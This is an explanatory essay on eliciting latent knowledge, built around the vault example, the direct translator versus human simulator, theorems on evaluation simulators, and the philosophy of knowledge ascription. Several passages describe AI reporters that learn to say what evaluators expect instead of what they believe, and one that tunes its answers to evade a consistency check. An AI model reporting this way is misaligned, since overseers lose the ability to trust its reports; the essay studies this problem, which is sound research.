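# Why reporting what a human knows requires an AI to model human beliefs and inferences

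## Four different reports: what is true, and what a person would say, believes and knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including things its questioners cannot check. "Latent" means hidden from the questioner. The obvious approach is to train the system on questions paired with people's answers. But the system can then learn to predict what a person would answer instead of reporting what it has worked out itself. The prediction and the honest answer are the same wherever people answer correctly. To make the prediction, the system needs some model of what the person has seen and what they would conclude from it. How detailed that model must be depends on what the system is reporting, and the ordinary phrase "what people know" can refer to several different reports.

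In this example, a vault holds a diamond on a pedestal. A guard watches the diamond through a camera, and an AI operates the vault's locks, sensors and traps. One night a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake. The AI had predicted the camera feed, which still shows what looks like a diamond on the pedestal. Someone now asks the AI whether the diamond is there.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the vault example, with human evaluators in the guard's role. The AI searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A sequence that protects the diamond and one that replaces it with a fake can lead to the same footage, and people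 will then rate them equally.

Christiano and colleagues argue that if an AI correctly forecasts what a camera will show after it stops showing the real room, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere. This inference is weaker when the fake is perfect, because an AI that had missed the swap would forecast the same picture. We therefore assume that this AI reached its forecast by working out that the real stone would leave the room and a copy would stay under the camera.

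The AI could now give any of four reports. It could state its own conclusion, that the diamond is gone. It could report that the guard would say the diamond is there, or that he believes it is there. Or it could report that he does not know the diamond is there, because nobody can know something that is false.

The guard's answer matches his belief here only because he is candid. A different guard might see the picture jump during the night, suspect a theft, and think by morning that the diamond has probably gone. When his employer rings, he says that all is well, because he had left his desk at the time and would rather not explain. He would still say yes, though he believes the answer is probably no. An AI that inferred his beliefs from his words would get him wrong. So would an AI that predicted his words from his beliefs alone, without considering who was asking and how a frank answer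 could get him into trouble.

| Report | Candid guard | Guard who hides his suspicion | Model of the vault | Model of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own conclusion on whether the diamond is there | No | No | Needed | Only his concepts and language |
| What the guard would say | Yes | Yes | Not needed, given the footage | Needed, including his motives |
| What the guard believes | Yes | Probably not | Not needed, given the footage | Needed |
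| Whether the guard knows that the diamond is there | No | No | Needed | Needed |

To work out the guard's belief, the AI needs the footage he sees. If that footage is in the future, the AI has to forecast it using its model of the vault. Once the AI has the footage, the real state of the vault makes no further difference to its answer about his belief. The guard would believe the same thing whether the vault had been robbed or left untouched, as long as the screen showed the same picture.

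The AI's own conclusion does not depend on the guard, but putting it into words he understands does. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that records what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". Someone or something has to convert the system's record into the person's terms.

Only the report of what the guard knows requires the AI to model both the vault and the guard, though the case of the swapped diamond doesn't show this. With a fake on the pedestal, the AI can answer "he doesn't know that it's there" from the vault alone. If the real diamond were there, the AI would have to consider the guard's beliefs too, since a guard who slept through his shift and has no opinion doesn't know it's there either. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) illustrates the comparison involved with Alice,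 who is judging whether Bob's beliefs are true. She can only compare them with her own beliefs, not directly with reality. The same is true of the AI, so if it is mistaken about the vault, it will be mistaken about what the guard knows, however well it understands him.

The AI's own conclusion, too, is a report of what is true only so far as the AI is right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives what the system itself takes to be most probable. An honest system with a poor model of the vault will say false things. The goal of ELK is honesty, with the expectation that a capable enough system will also be right on the questions that matter. The system may be better placed than its questioner because it has sensors he lacks, or because it gets more out of the same evidence. Friedl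 and colleagues illustrate the second case with a drone whose laser scanner sends its readings both to the drone's AI and to a person who cannot interpret them.

### Two senses of "reporting what a human knows"

The phrase can mean answering as a human would. In this sense, an AI reporting what the guard knows answers from his information, including his errors, and tells the employer that the diamond is on its pedestal. People often use "know" this loosely, as in "as far as the guard knows, it's there", which can be true even if the diamond is gone.

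It can also mean stating which things the human knows. Such a statement, called a knowledge ascription, is correct only if the thing known is true. In the robbed vault, the AI therefore has to say that the guard does not know that the diamond is on its pedestal. The two requests sound almost alike, but they have opposite answers in this case.

The four reports also differ in how much an employer can learn from them. If the AI answers as the guard would, the employer learns only what he could have learned by calling the guard. He can learn something about the vault from a report of what the guard knows, though not always much. "The guard doesn't know that the diamond is there" might mean that the diamond is gone, or only that the guard was asleep. If the AI adds that the guard firmly believes the diamond is there, and has good grounds for believing it, the employer has reason to suspect that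 it is gone. To be told directly that it is missing, he needs the AI's own conclusion.

Theories of knowledge also address when a true belief counts as knowledge, such as whether the suspicious guard, whose true belief rests on one jump in the picture, knows that the diamond is gone. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of knowledge is universally accepted, and they use "knowledge" in its common-sense meaning. The requirement that knowledge be true is enough to tell the four reports apart.

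### The predictor and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues divide the vault's AI into two parts. The **predictor** takes the first part of the video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. They picture it working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into video. The **reporter** is a second output attached to the first stage, so it can use everything the predictor has inferred. It answers questions in human language.

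The developers first try to train the reporter by supervised learning on human answers. A weak AI runs the vault so clumsily that people can tell exactly what happened from the video and the actions. It may occasionally try to tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that anyone would spot. People watch these scenes and write down the answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A training program puts the same questions to the reporter, measures how far its answers depart from the human ones, called the loss, and slightly adjusts the reporter's internal numbers to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times. The developers must leave out scenes that would deceive people, because nobody can supply reliable answers for them. They can only hope that a reporter trained on easy scenes will also answer honestly about hard ones.

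Christiano and colleagues find the hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to build an understanding of the scene anyway, and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words. A reporter that does this, translating what the predictor has worked out into human concepts, is a **direct translator**. It answers no for the swapped diamond.

The reporter they fear is the **human simulator**, which doesn't use most of the predictor's computation. It reports what a person would conclude from the video, the actions and the predicted footage. In the swapped-diamond example, it answers yes. They say the direct translator gives what the human "should believe", while the human simulator gives what the human "would believe" on seeing the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that produce identical footage,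 one with the diamond in place and one without. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

On the easy scenes the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss, so the human answers alone don't determine which reporter training will produce. Mistakes in those answers count against the truthful reporter. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which trainers want a language model to stop saying that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so they mark a long list of answers right or wrong. If they mark even one answer incorrectly, the rule "tell the questioner what he thinks is the truth" still fits the whole list, but "tell the truth" no longer does.

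The difference matters if the diamond's owner lets the AI carry out only plans after which the reporter indicates that the diamond is safe. The swap fails this test if the reporter is a direct translator but passes if it is a human simulator, in which case the search for good plans will again favour any plan that deceives whoever is watching. The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the cameras at once. They would also rather avoid a world in which people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

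Christiano had described the worry under other names in blog posts before the ARC report. He imagined an AI that learns to do a job, such as making money for him, while also learning to answer questions about what is happening in the world from a training set of questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, he wants to hear about the merger. He called answering honestly, to the best of the system's ability, the *intended policy*. Under the *instrumental policy*, the system answers well only because good answers get a low loss, and it will stop answering well when that changes. The simplest case is predicting what a human would say, but the instrumental policy covers any way of fitting answers to whatever scores them. In another post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he added that a system might learn to answer as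 humans would even if it had no other use for a predictive model of them.

His impression was that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected sufficiently capable models to settle on the intended policy, and that many alignment researchers doubted the whole approach. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the ARC report's terms to contrast a direct translator with a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues broaden "human simulator" to "evaluation simulator" because the mechanism that scores a system's answers need not be a person.

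The human simulator doesn't quite match any one of the four reports. Christiano and colleagues define it by what a person would believe, but a training set contains only what people said. This makes no difference if the labellers are careful and have nothing to hide. But if some of them resemble the guard with the guilty conscience, the reporter with the lowest loss is the one that predicts their words, which requires modelling their motives as well as their beliefs. Asking a human simulator directly about knowledge doesn't help either. If asked whether the candid guard knows that the diamond is there, it will say yes, because a person watching the same screen would think the guard was looking straight at the diamond. A direct translator would say no, because the diamond on the screen is a fake.

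## Why human-labelled answers cannot tell honest reporting from imitation

Christiano wrote the direct translator and the human simulator as two formulas before the ARC report appeared. The formulas are greatly simplified, and he did not think that people really reason this way. But they let us work out for which scenes the two reporters give the same answer.

The formula for the human simulator starts from a person's model of the world:

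- S is the set of all the courses that events could take. One member of S, written s, might be "a thief takes the diamond at midnight and leaves a copy in its place".
- P gives the probability of each s before the person has looked at the camera.
- O gives the observations that each s would produce, such as an hour of video.
- ω, the Greek letter omega, stands for the observations the person actually gets.

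Someone now asks the person a question, q. An ideally careful person would throw out every s that would have produced observations other than ω, scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one, and answer from those. In symbols:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The bar means "given that", so P(s | O(s) = ω) is the probability of each course of events given that it would produce ω. Answer is the step that turns these probabilities into a reply, such as "yes, almost certainly". The formula leaves out the slips that real people make, which a reporter trained on their answers could learn to copy.

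The AI's model has the same structure, with S′, P′ and O′ in place of S, P and O. It forecasts the same camera, so ω means the same thing for both. S′, however, may divide up the world in a way that no person does, so an honest AI needs a map, c, that takes each s′ to the s that describes the same events in human terms:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The AI uses its own model to work out from ω which s′ are probable, then converts the result with c before answering. The map c could be complicated and hard to learn, and the human simulator doesn't need it.

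A human simulator maps the AI's states to human ones by way of the footage. The map c sends a vault with the real stone and a vault with a perfect copy to two different members of S, but the human simulator has to treat them alike because both produce the same footage ω.

### The vault in numbers

The two answers can be far apart. In an invented example, the guard thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of a theft tonight, and that 1 thief in 100 would manage to leave a convincing picture on the screen. The AI has worked out that tonight's sequence of actions will let a thief in, that he will almost certainly take the stone, and that his camera trick has about a 1 in 2 chance of working. The guard can see the same list of actions but doesn't understand it.

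| Course of events | Picture on the screen | Guard's probability beforehand | AI's probability beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Theft with a faked picture | Diamond | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| Theft in plain view | Empty pedestal | 0.0099 | 0.50 |

Suppose the screen shows a diamond, which rules out a theft in plain view. The guard's two remaining probabilities, 0.99 and 0.0001, add up to 0.9901, so his probability of theft is 0.0001 / 0.9901, or about 0.0001. The AI's remaining probabilities are 0.01 and 0.49, so its probability of theft is 0.49 / 0.50, or 0.98. If the owner asks whether the diamond is there, HumanAnswer is yes and IntendedAnswer is no.

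The guard reasoned correctly when he looked at the screen and lowered his probability of theft from 0.01 to 0.0001. He is wrong because he started with bad estimates of how often thieves come and how skilled they are, and a more intelligent guard with the same estimates would be just as wrong.

Suppose the screen shows an empty pedestal. Only the theft in plain view fits this image, so the guard and the AI both give theft a probability of 1, and both formulas give the answer no, despite their large disagreement beforehand. If a faulty camera showed an empty pedestal 1 time in 10,000 when the stone was there, the guard's probability of theft would be about 0.99 and the AI's would still be almost exactly 1, so both would still answer no.

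### What more labels can add

A label is a person's answer about a scene, and the scene can affect that answer only through what the person saw. HumanAnswer will therefore match every label that a careful person gives, whichever scenes the trainers choose, while IntendedAnswer will match only where the person and the AI agree.

If the training data leaves out scenes like the swapped diamond, the honest reporter and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, and ten million more labels on quiet nights and open thefts would not separate them. Including such scenes is worse, because the guard labels them "yes, it's there" and training then favours the human simulator, which gives the same answer.

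The trainers could look for better labellers. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the scenes, knowing what he did. A reporter that imitates an onlooker would get some of these labels wrong. But another reporter would get them right by inferring as much as any person could from the video and the actions. It would fail only when the tampering relied on something that no person understands, and the operator cannot stage tampering of that kind. Christiano and colleagues also consider labellers who learn new science with the help of AI assistants, and again they find a reporter that imitates the improved labeller. Better labellers reduce the number of scenes on which imitation misleads the owner, but they remove the problem only if they can never be fooled, because then imitating them gives the same answers as telling the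 truth.

### Mistakes in the labels

Most of the ARC report assumes that the labels contain no errors, although some other writers consider errors the main obstacle. Any systematic error favours the human simulator, which can copy it.

A learner that favours honesty can tolerate a few labelling errors, but more labels with the same error rate can still tip it towards imitation. Suppose that it picks the reporter with the fewest points, that each mismatched label adds a point, and that the human simulator starts with 5 points. Suppose also that 1 scene in 1,000 fools the labellers but not the AI. With 3,000 labels, the direct translator mismatches 3, so the learner picks it over the human simulator, which has 5 points. With 8,000 labels, the direct translator mismatches 8, so the learner picks the human simulator.

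Christiano and colleagues roughly estimate how accurate the labels would need to be. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. If training takes a billion labels and none of them may be wrong, the rate has to be around 1 in a billion. They think labellers might reach this level with extreme care, but that such care over every label could cost too much.

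One remedy that Christiano and colleagues propose is to stop asking for exact imitation. In the faulty camera example, the guard gave theft a probability of 0.99 and the AI gave it almost 1. Rewarding the reporter for matching the guard's number would penalise the AI for being more accurate than he is, even on an easy scene. They would instead show the labeller two answers and penalise one only if it is unambiguously worse than the other. This is harder to apply when the answers are probabilities, because a reporter that gave the diamond a 10 per cent chance of staying in place may not have been clearly wrong if it does stay. They expect to solve this problem.

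They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, so that he withholds any verdict he has reason to doubt. Trainers could also search for the few labels that most push the reporter towards imitation, then recheck or drop them. Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about these remedies, and worry more about what the learner will do when the labels are perfect.

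Some mistakes do not favour imitation. If the guard presses the wrong key at random 2 times in 100, neither reporter can predict when, and on average the slips count against both equally.

### The 2026 theorems

Friedl and colleagues build this difference between random and predictable mistakes into a formal account of ELK. They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables joined by arrows. Some variables are facts about the world, some are decisions, and one is the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first affects the second, and an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker has that information.

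In a diagram of the vault, Y would represent whether the diamond is on the pedestal. An arrow runs from Y to the camera picture, and arrows run from the picture to the AI's answer, D, and to the evaluator's verdict, E. The AI may have other information, perhaps from a sensor in the door. The score is 1 if D matches E and 0 if it doesn't. No arrow runs from Y to the score, because the developers cannot score an answer against a fact they cannot observe.

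An honest answer here is the AI's best guess about Y, however confident the AI is. If the AI assigns theft a probability of 0.98, the honest answer is "it's gone", and it would be the same at 0.51.

A football referee can give an honest call that is false. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, he lacks information. He trusts his linesmen, who are right 99 per cent of the time, but today they are wrong. In another, he has a bad model of his situation. The linesmen are always right, but he believes they have taken bribes and overrules them. Friedl and colleagues prove, for a broad class of diagrams, that an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if it has enough information to settle the question and a good enough model to use it.

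An evaluator who always knew the truth could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. This would work even for the referee with fallible linesmen. If an infallible video review checked all his calls after the match and he earned a bonus for each correct one, he would do best to report what he thought most likely.

A fallible evaluator's mistakes encourage imitation when the AI can foresee them. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the AI observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The guard's mistake about the faked picture is learnable because the AI expects that the diamond is gone and that the guard will say it's there. If the AI had missed the theft too, the guard's label would still be wrong, but it would match the AI's honest answer and so wouldn't encourage imitation.

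Their Theorem 5.1 states that when training includes learnable mistakes, every **robustly capable** agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator, their broader term for a human simulator. A robustly capable agent chooses the highest-scoring way of answering under every change of circumstances considered. The theorem holds because the score depends on matching the verdict, so an agent with the best possible score gives the verdict it expects, even where it believes something else.

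Friedl and colleagues define an agent as honest only if all its answers are honest, so a single scene of this kind makes it dishonest. An agent that repeated one popular error and told the truth about everything else would fail this strict standard. When they restate the theorem in their appendix, they require the agent to be optimal only on some of the training data. Read that way, the proof shows that the agent answers dishonestly in training but does not establish how it would answer elsewhere.

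Economists and statisticians have ways of paying people to reveal what they believe, but applying these to an AI requires someone to record the outcome correctly. One method, a proper scoring rule, gives a forecaster the best average result when he reports his real probabilities. For example, the penalty could be the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for a theft and 0 for no theft. An AI that puts theft at 0.98 would then get the smallest average penalty by reporting 0.98. But if the guard records the outcome, he will write "no theft", and the AI will minimise its penalty by reporting a number close to 0, which is an accurate forecast of what the guard will write. Friedl and colleagues also point out that such payment schemes reward people for honesty in the situation at hand, while ELK calls for an AI that stays honest in use, when nobody is scoring its answers.

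In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator no longer makes mistakes in training but is wrong in some circumstances that training never covers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the training method does not favour one agent over another when both do equally well in training. They prove that such a method may produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof compares two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the evaluator's verdict. Both lead to the same answers in training, so an agent that pursues the second goal gets a perfect score. Outside training, the evaluator is sometimes wrong, and the agent then gives his wrong answer. Because the method selects only for a perfect score, it may produce this agent. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty. All his labels are right, because the training set contains only code that he can judge.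 An AI trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say about it. The developers will find out which only when the AI meets a fault too subtle for him to notice.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question plainly refers to one of them. In Christiano's notation, S′ and S would match, so c would not be needed. The assumption makes the negative results more worrying, because the simulator remains a danger even when no translation is needed. Without the assumption, honesty is also harder to define. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

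They acknowledge another generous assumption, that the evaluator's model of the world is correct and he therefore goes wrong only when he lacks information. The guard in the numerical example doesn't fit this assumption, since he has mistaken ideas about thieves. This hardly affects the theorems, because the proofs use the evaluator's verdicts, not how he reached them.

Theorem 5.1 requires that the AI's answer not influence anything else that affects its score. The vault example could easily violate this condition. Suppose the AI says the diamond is gone, and the owner opens the vault to look before anyone scores the answer. The answer has then changed what the evaluator knows, so the theorem doesn't apply. Theorem 5.2 does not need this condition.

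The assumption that agents are optimal matters more. Suppose 3 training scenes in 10,000 fool the labellers but not the AI. An honest agent would match 99.97 per cent of the labels, and a perfect simulator would match all of them. Theorem 5.1 excludes the honest agent only because it falls 0.03 per cent short of the maximum. Real training usually stops below the maximum, and a run that stopped at 99.9 per cent could end with either agent. So a few learnable mistakes don't make dishonesty certain in practice, but they do cause further training on the same labels to push towards it.

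Theorem 5.2 depends almost entirely on indifference, the assumption that a method may output any agent with a perfect training score. If the simulator is one of these agents, the conclusion follows in a line or two. The harder part is stating the problem precisely enough to show which premise a solution would have to violate.

The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as covering any training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour. But a method that scores only behaviour can still favour one of two agents that behave identically in training. Training adjusts a particular network from a particular starting point, and it ends with one of the many sets of weights that would fit the labels. Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could output either agent, so the theorem limits what developers can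 be sure of. It does not estimate how often training would produce a simulator, and it would not apply to a method that someone had shown to favour honest agents.

The learner's built-in preferences could therefore determine which kind of reporter training produces. Good labels may be enough, even with some mistakes, if the learner favours direct translation, but perfect labels will still produce a human simulator if it favours imitation. Which one it favours may depend on which reporter is simpler or quicker to compute.

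Developers can also add preferences of their own. Christiano and colleagues propose judging the pattern of a reporter's answers across many scenes, as well as each answer. In their example, the AI's plan contains an innocent-looking step that leads to camera tampering 49 times in 100, while people put the chance at 1 in 100. Separately, the vault has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping the thief, so the picture will look fine in about half the cases. A person who sees a fine picture considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and does not expect both. A human simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in another 25 per cent, but hardly ever both together, whereas unrelated reports would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. A direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 per cent, and its two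 reports are unrelated.

Trainers could penalise a reporter whose answers show this odd connection, even without knowing which scenes involved tampering. But a dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the connection disappeared. Christiano and colleagues sketch how it might do so, and think this could take less computation than translating honestly.

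## What it takes to say that a person, or an AI, knows something

Of the four reports that the AI could give, only the one about what the guard *knows* depends on both the vault and the guard. The argument that this report requires a model of the guard has five steps, in which p stands for any statement, such as "the diamond is on its pedestal":

1. A person knows p only if p is true, so the system must settle whether p is true.
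2. A person knows p only if he takes p to be true, so the system must settle whether he does.
3. A true belief is not knowledge if it rests on the wrong kind of evidence or reasoning, so the system must settle what the belief rests on.
4. In a new situation, the system cannot look up the person's belief, or what it rests on, in a record of his past answers.
5. The system therefore needs something that carries his evidence and his inferences over to the new situation.

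Because knowledge requires truth and belief, there is a limit to how confident the AI can be that the guard knows the diamond is there. If the AI thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the diamond is there, it can give at most a 2 per cent chance that the guard knows it is. If there is also, independently, an even chance that he slept all night and has no opinion, the limit falls to 1 per cent.

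The AI has to settle whether p is true only when it is judging whether someone knows *that* p. *Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) points out that you can say Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where to buy one yourself. Similarly, if the AI loses its camera feed and the guard keeps his, the AI can report that he knows *whether* the diamond is there. It needs only grounds for thinking that his picture is good and that he is watching it, not an opinion about the diamond.

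### True beliefs that fall short of knowledge

On the classical view, knowledge is justified true belief. A person knows something if it is true, he believes it, and he has good reason to believe it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published cases that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge. Phillips and colleagues give a simple one. John puts his house key in his jacket pocket, and it falls straight out. Another house key, which he has forgotten about, is in the jacket's other pocket. He believes that he has a house key in his pocket, and he does, but it seems wrong to say that he knows it.

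Something similar could happen at the vault. The diamond is in place, but an engineer tested the system that afternoon and left an old recording playing. The guard sees the diamond on his screen and believes that it is there. He is right, and he has no reason to distrust the screen. Yet he would have seen the same picture if a thief had emptied the vault an hour earlier, so he doesn't seem to know that the diamond is there.

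On an ordinary night, when the screen shows the live picture, he does know. On both nights the diamond is there, he believes it is, and he sees the same thing. An AI that checked only the facts and his belief would give the same answer for both nights and be wrong about one, so it must also work out what his belief is based on.

These nights differ in the wiring, not in the guard's mind, so even a perfect model of his mind would not help the AI tell them apart. The AI needs to know where the picture on his screen comes from. In other cases the difference is in his reasoning. If a guard ignores a working screen and believes the diamond is there because his horoscope promised a quiet night, he may be right, but he doesn't know it.

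Philosophers have debated for decades exactly what a true belief needs in order to be knowledge, and they still disagree (Antilici 2024, *Knowledge First*). Each of the main proposals would require the AI to calculate something different.

If knowledge is justified true belief, the AI has to work out how strongly the guard's evidence supports his belief. It could reason from his observations, ω, as the careful person in Christiano's formula does. It would then need a threshold for how strong the support must be, and a way to check that the guard believes p because of this evidence. It would also have to judge his starting estimates, since a guard with no grounds for thinking thieves rare may not be justified in trusting the screen. But ω is the same for the recording and the live picture, so on this analysis the lucky guard knows that the diamond is there.

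On a reliability analysis, a true belief is knowledge if the person formed it by a method that usually leads to true beliefs. The AI then needs the success rate of the guard's method, which depends on how it describes that method. If the engineer leaves a recording on for one night a year, "believing what the vault screen shows" is very reliable, but "believing an old recording" sounds much less so. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and the AI can't calculate a rate until someone chooses a description. Even the narrower description may give a high rate. If thieves succeed on 1 night in 100, a guard who watched only recordings would still be right on 99 nights in 100.

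On a safety analysis, a true belief is knowledge only if the person could not easily have been wrong. The AI could test this by using its predictor to run 1,000 slightly different versions of the night. Suppose a thief gets the diamond in 30 of them. The guard is never wrong if he has a live picture, because he sees an empty pedestal in all 30, but he is wrong 30 times if he is watching the recording. Someone still has to tell the AI whether 30 in 1,000 counts as "easily". And if the vault is so secure that no thief succeeds in any version, the guard's belief counts as safe even with the recording, though it still seems odd to say that he knows the diamond is there.

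The safety calculation requires the most from the AI's model of the guard. The AI has to predict what he would believe on 1,000 nights that never happened, so it can't look up the answers in his past responses.

### Attributing knowledge without attributing belief

In *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson rejects the view that knowledge is belief plus truth and good evidence, which the five steps may seem to assume. As Antilici explains, Williamson recommends that philosophers stop trying to analyse knowledge in terms of anything more basic and use it to explain other things instead.

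The argument needs only the claim that nobody knows p without believing it, which can be true even if belief is not an ingredient of knowledge. Every dog is an animal, but a child can recognise a dog without first checking that it's an animal. In the same way, an AI might recognise knowledge directly, from signs such as a guard sitting awake in front of a live picture, without separately working out what he believes.

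Phillips and colleagues argue that people and other primates do something like this. In one experiment they describe, chimpanzees competing with another chimpanzee for hidden food behaved differently depending on whether the rival had seen where the food ended up. But they treated a rival with a false belief about the food like one who was ignorant. When someone took the food out and put it back in the same container while the rival was away, the rival's belief was still true, but only by luck, as with the guard and his recording. The chimpanzees didn't treat this rival as knowing where the food was.

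Rhesus monkeys show a similar pattern. When a person watches an object go into one box, the monkeys look longer if she then reaches into another, which suggests that they expected her to search in the right place. If the object moves while she is looking away, they look equally long whichever box she reaches into, so they seem to make no prediction about where she will search.

To show that apes represent knowledge and not just what another animal can see, Phillips and colleagues cite cases in which another individual knows more than the ape. Chimpanzees and bonobos could not see where someone was hiding food, but they watched a person who could. They then preferred the container that the person reached for. They ignored the reach when they had seen for themselves that the food was in the other container, so they were not simply copying it.

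Evidence from children supports this too. Six-month-olds who see someone repeatedly choose one object over another expect her to keep choosing it, but only if she could see both objects. Young children learn to say that someone who has never looked in a drawer doesn't know what is in it. They do this a few months before they pass false-belief tests, which ask what a mistaken person will think or do. Phillips and colleagues report that adults judge what someone knows more quickly than what he believes. That would be surprising if they had to work out the belief first, though they might also be slower to judge beliefs because "believes" is an odd word for someone who plainly knows.

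The journal printed commentaries alongside the paper. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, agrees that knowing is more than being right. She adds that because knowledge entails true belief, it can be hard to explain why we see an action as driven by one rather than the other, and she proposes a simpler account of knowledge to address this. Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, finds the arguments sound but points to many cases where belief seems to come before knowledge in children's development. Bender and Gatewood (2021) question whether knowledge and belief are distinct kinds of state, and argue that culture and language shape how they relate. In a separate reply, Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, answer "yes and no", depending on the type of knowledge.

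The animal evidence isn't uniform either. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, describes a study in which great apes passed a false-belief task when the experimenters measured where the apes looked in anticipation. Phillips and colleagues call the evidence on apes mixed and rely more on the evidence from monkeys.

Antilici makes the most detailed case against the developmental evidence. In most of the experiments, the person either has both knowledge and belief or has neither, so the results cannot show which of them the children are tracking. For example, someone who sees both objects knows and believes that there are two, while someone who sees only one neither knows nor believes that there is another. Situations like that of the chimpanzee's lucky rival could separate the two. Five-year-olds do fail to predict what someone with a luckily true belief will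 do, but in the same set of studies they did no better when the person had watched the object move and plainly knew where it was.

He also accuses Phillips and colleagues of a double standard. Many psychologists deny that three-year-olds have a concept of belief because they don't yet grasp that a mind can represent the world wrongly. By that standard, three-year-olds have no adult concept of knowledge either. If children only need to notice that people represent the world differently, three-year-olds may well have both concepts. Three-year-olds who guess that Linda's cat is in one place, and are then told that Linda thinks it is in another, can say where she will look. Western children pass this test before they pass the one with the drawer.

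The evidence therefore leaves it open whether children attribute knowledge before they can attribute belief. If Phillips and colleagues are right, an AI could skip calculating the guard's belief separately, but it would still have to keep track of what he had seen. It would also be badly equipped for the other reports. Like the monkeys, it could register that the guard of the robbed vault doesn't know where the diamond is without being able to predict what he would say if asked. To predict his confident "yes", it needs to represent his false belief.

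### Could a table of correlations do the job?

A sceptic might accept everything so far and still deny that the AI needs a model of anyone's mind. The AI could instead use a table that lists the right answer for each combination of circumstances, such as whether the guard was in his chair and whether the screen was on.

Research on infants raises similar doubts. *Neural signatures for sustaining object representations attributed to others in preverbal human infants* describes accounts on which infants store links between people and objects, form associations, or apply rules about behaviour, without ascribing mental states to anyone. In *Vicarious representation*, Nanay (2020) suggests that animals and infants under 12 months attribute properties to objects from another individual's position. For instance, a chimpanzee might see a banana as within its rival's reach without thinking about what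 the rival sees or thinks. Nanay argues that this explains the most convincing experiments on primates.

A table works well when new cases resemble old ones. If the guard's screen has always shown the live picture, the rule "if he was awake, he knows" has given the right answer every night, and it will keep doing so until the engineer leaves a recording on. So the claim that the AI cannot look up the guard's beliefs holds only for cases that differ from past ones in a way that matters.

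Such cases are hard to avoid once several circumstances can vary. If 20 circumstances can each be present or absent, the table has 1,048,576 rows, and 10,000 nights of training would fill fewer than 1 in 100 of them. An AI that is right about most of the other rows can't be looking them up. It must have found some regularity, perhaps that people don't act on information that never reached them. If that regularity covers recordings, telephone calls and written warnings, and also what the guard concludes when he puts them together, the AI can use it to account for his evidence and inferences in new situations. That is enough for the argument, whether or not it should be called a model of a mind, and the sceptic may be right to resist that name.

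Christiano and colleagues similarly claim that an AI that can predict both the truth and people's judgements must have a relatively clear model of human inferences, and so should find it fairly easy to point out where a person might be wrong. They don't argue for this at length, and an AI that relies on a collection of shortcuts might predict a wrong judgement without being able to say which step in the person's reasoning failed.

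### When does the AI itself know?

Eliciting latent knowledge assumes that the AI knows something, yet Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect to have one before they have solved the problem. Until then, they rely on human judgement to decide whether an AI knew a better answer than the one it gave. They consider this unsatisfying but workable, because the failures they have found so far are clear. They would count it as significant progress if a training method worked so well that people had to argue about whether the AI really knew.

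They list seven features that together strongly suggest that an AI knew the better answer. Suppose the thief's copy sparkles slightly less than the real diamond. The guard can't see the difference, but the AI correctly predicts the duller sparkle. When asked whether the diamond is there, the AI says yes.

| Feature | In the vault |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the real world | It is about whether a particular stone is on the pedestal |
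| The two answers are very different | They are "yes" and "no" |
| The thing in question has observable effects that the person roughly understands | A stone on the pedestal shows up on camera |
| The AI understands how the person uses the relevant words, and would answer correctly where he could find out the answer himself, if this lowered its loss | It answers correctly about quiet nights and open thefts |
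| The thing in question matters to the AI's training task | The right forecast depends on which stone is there |
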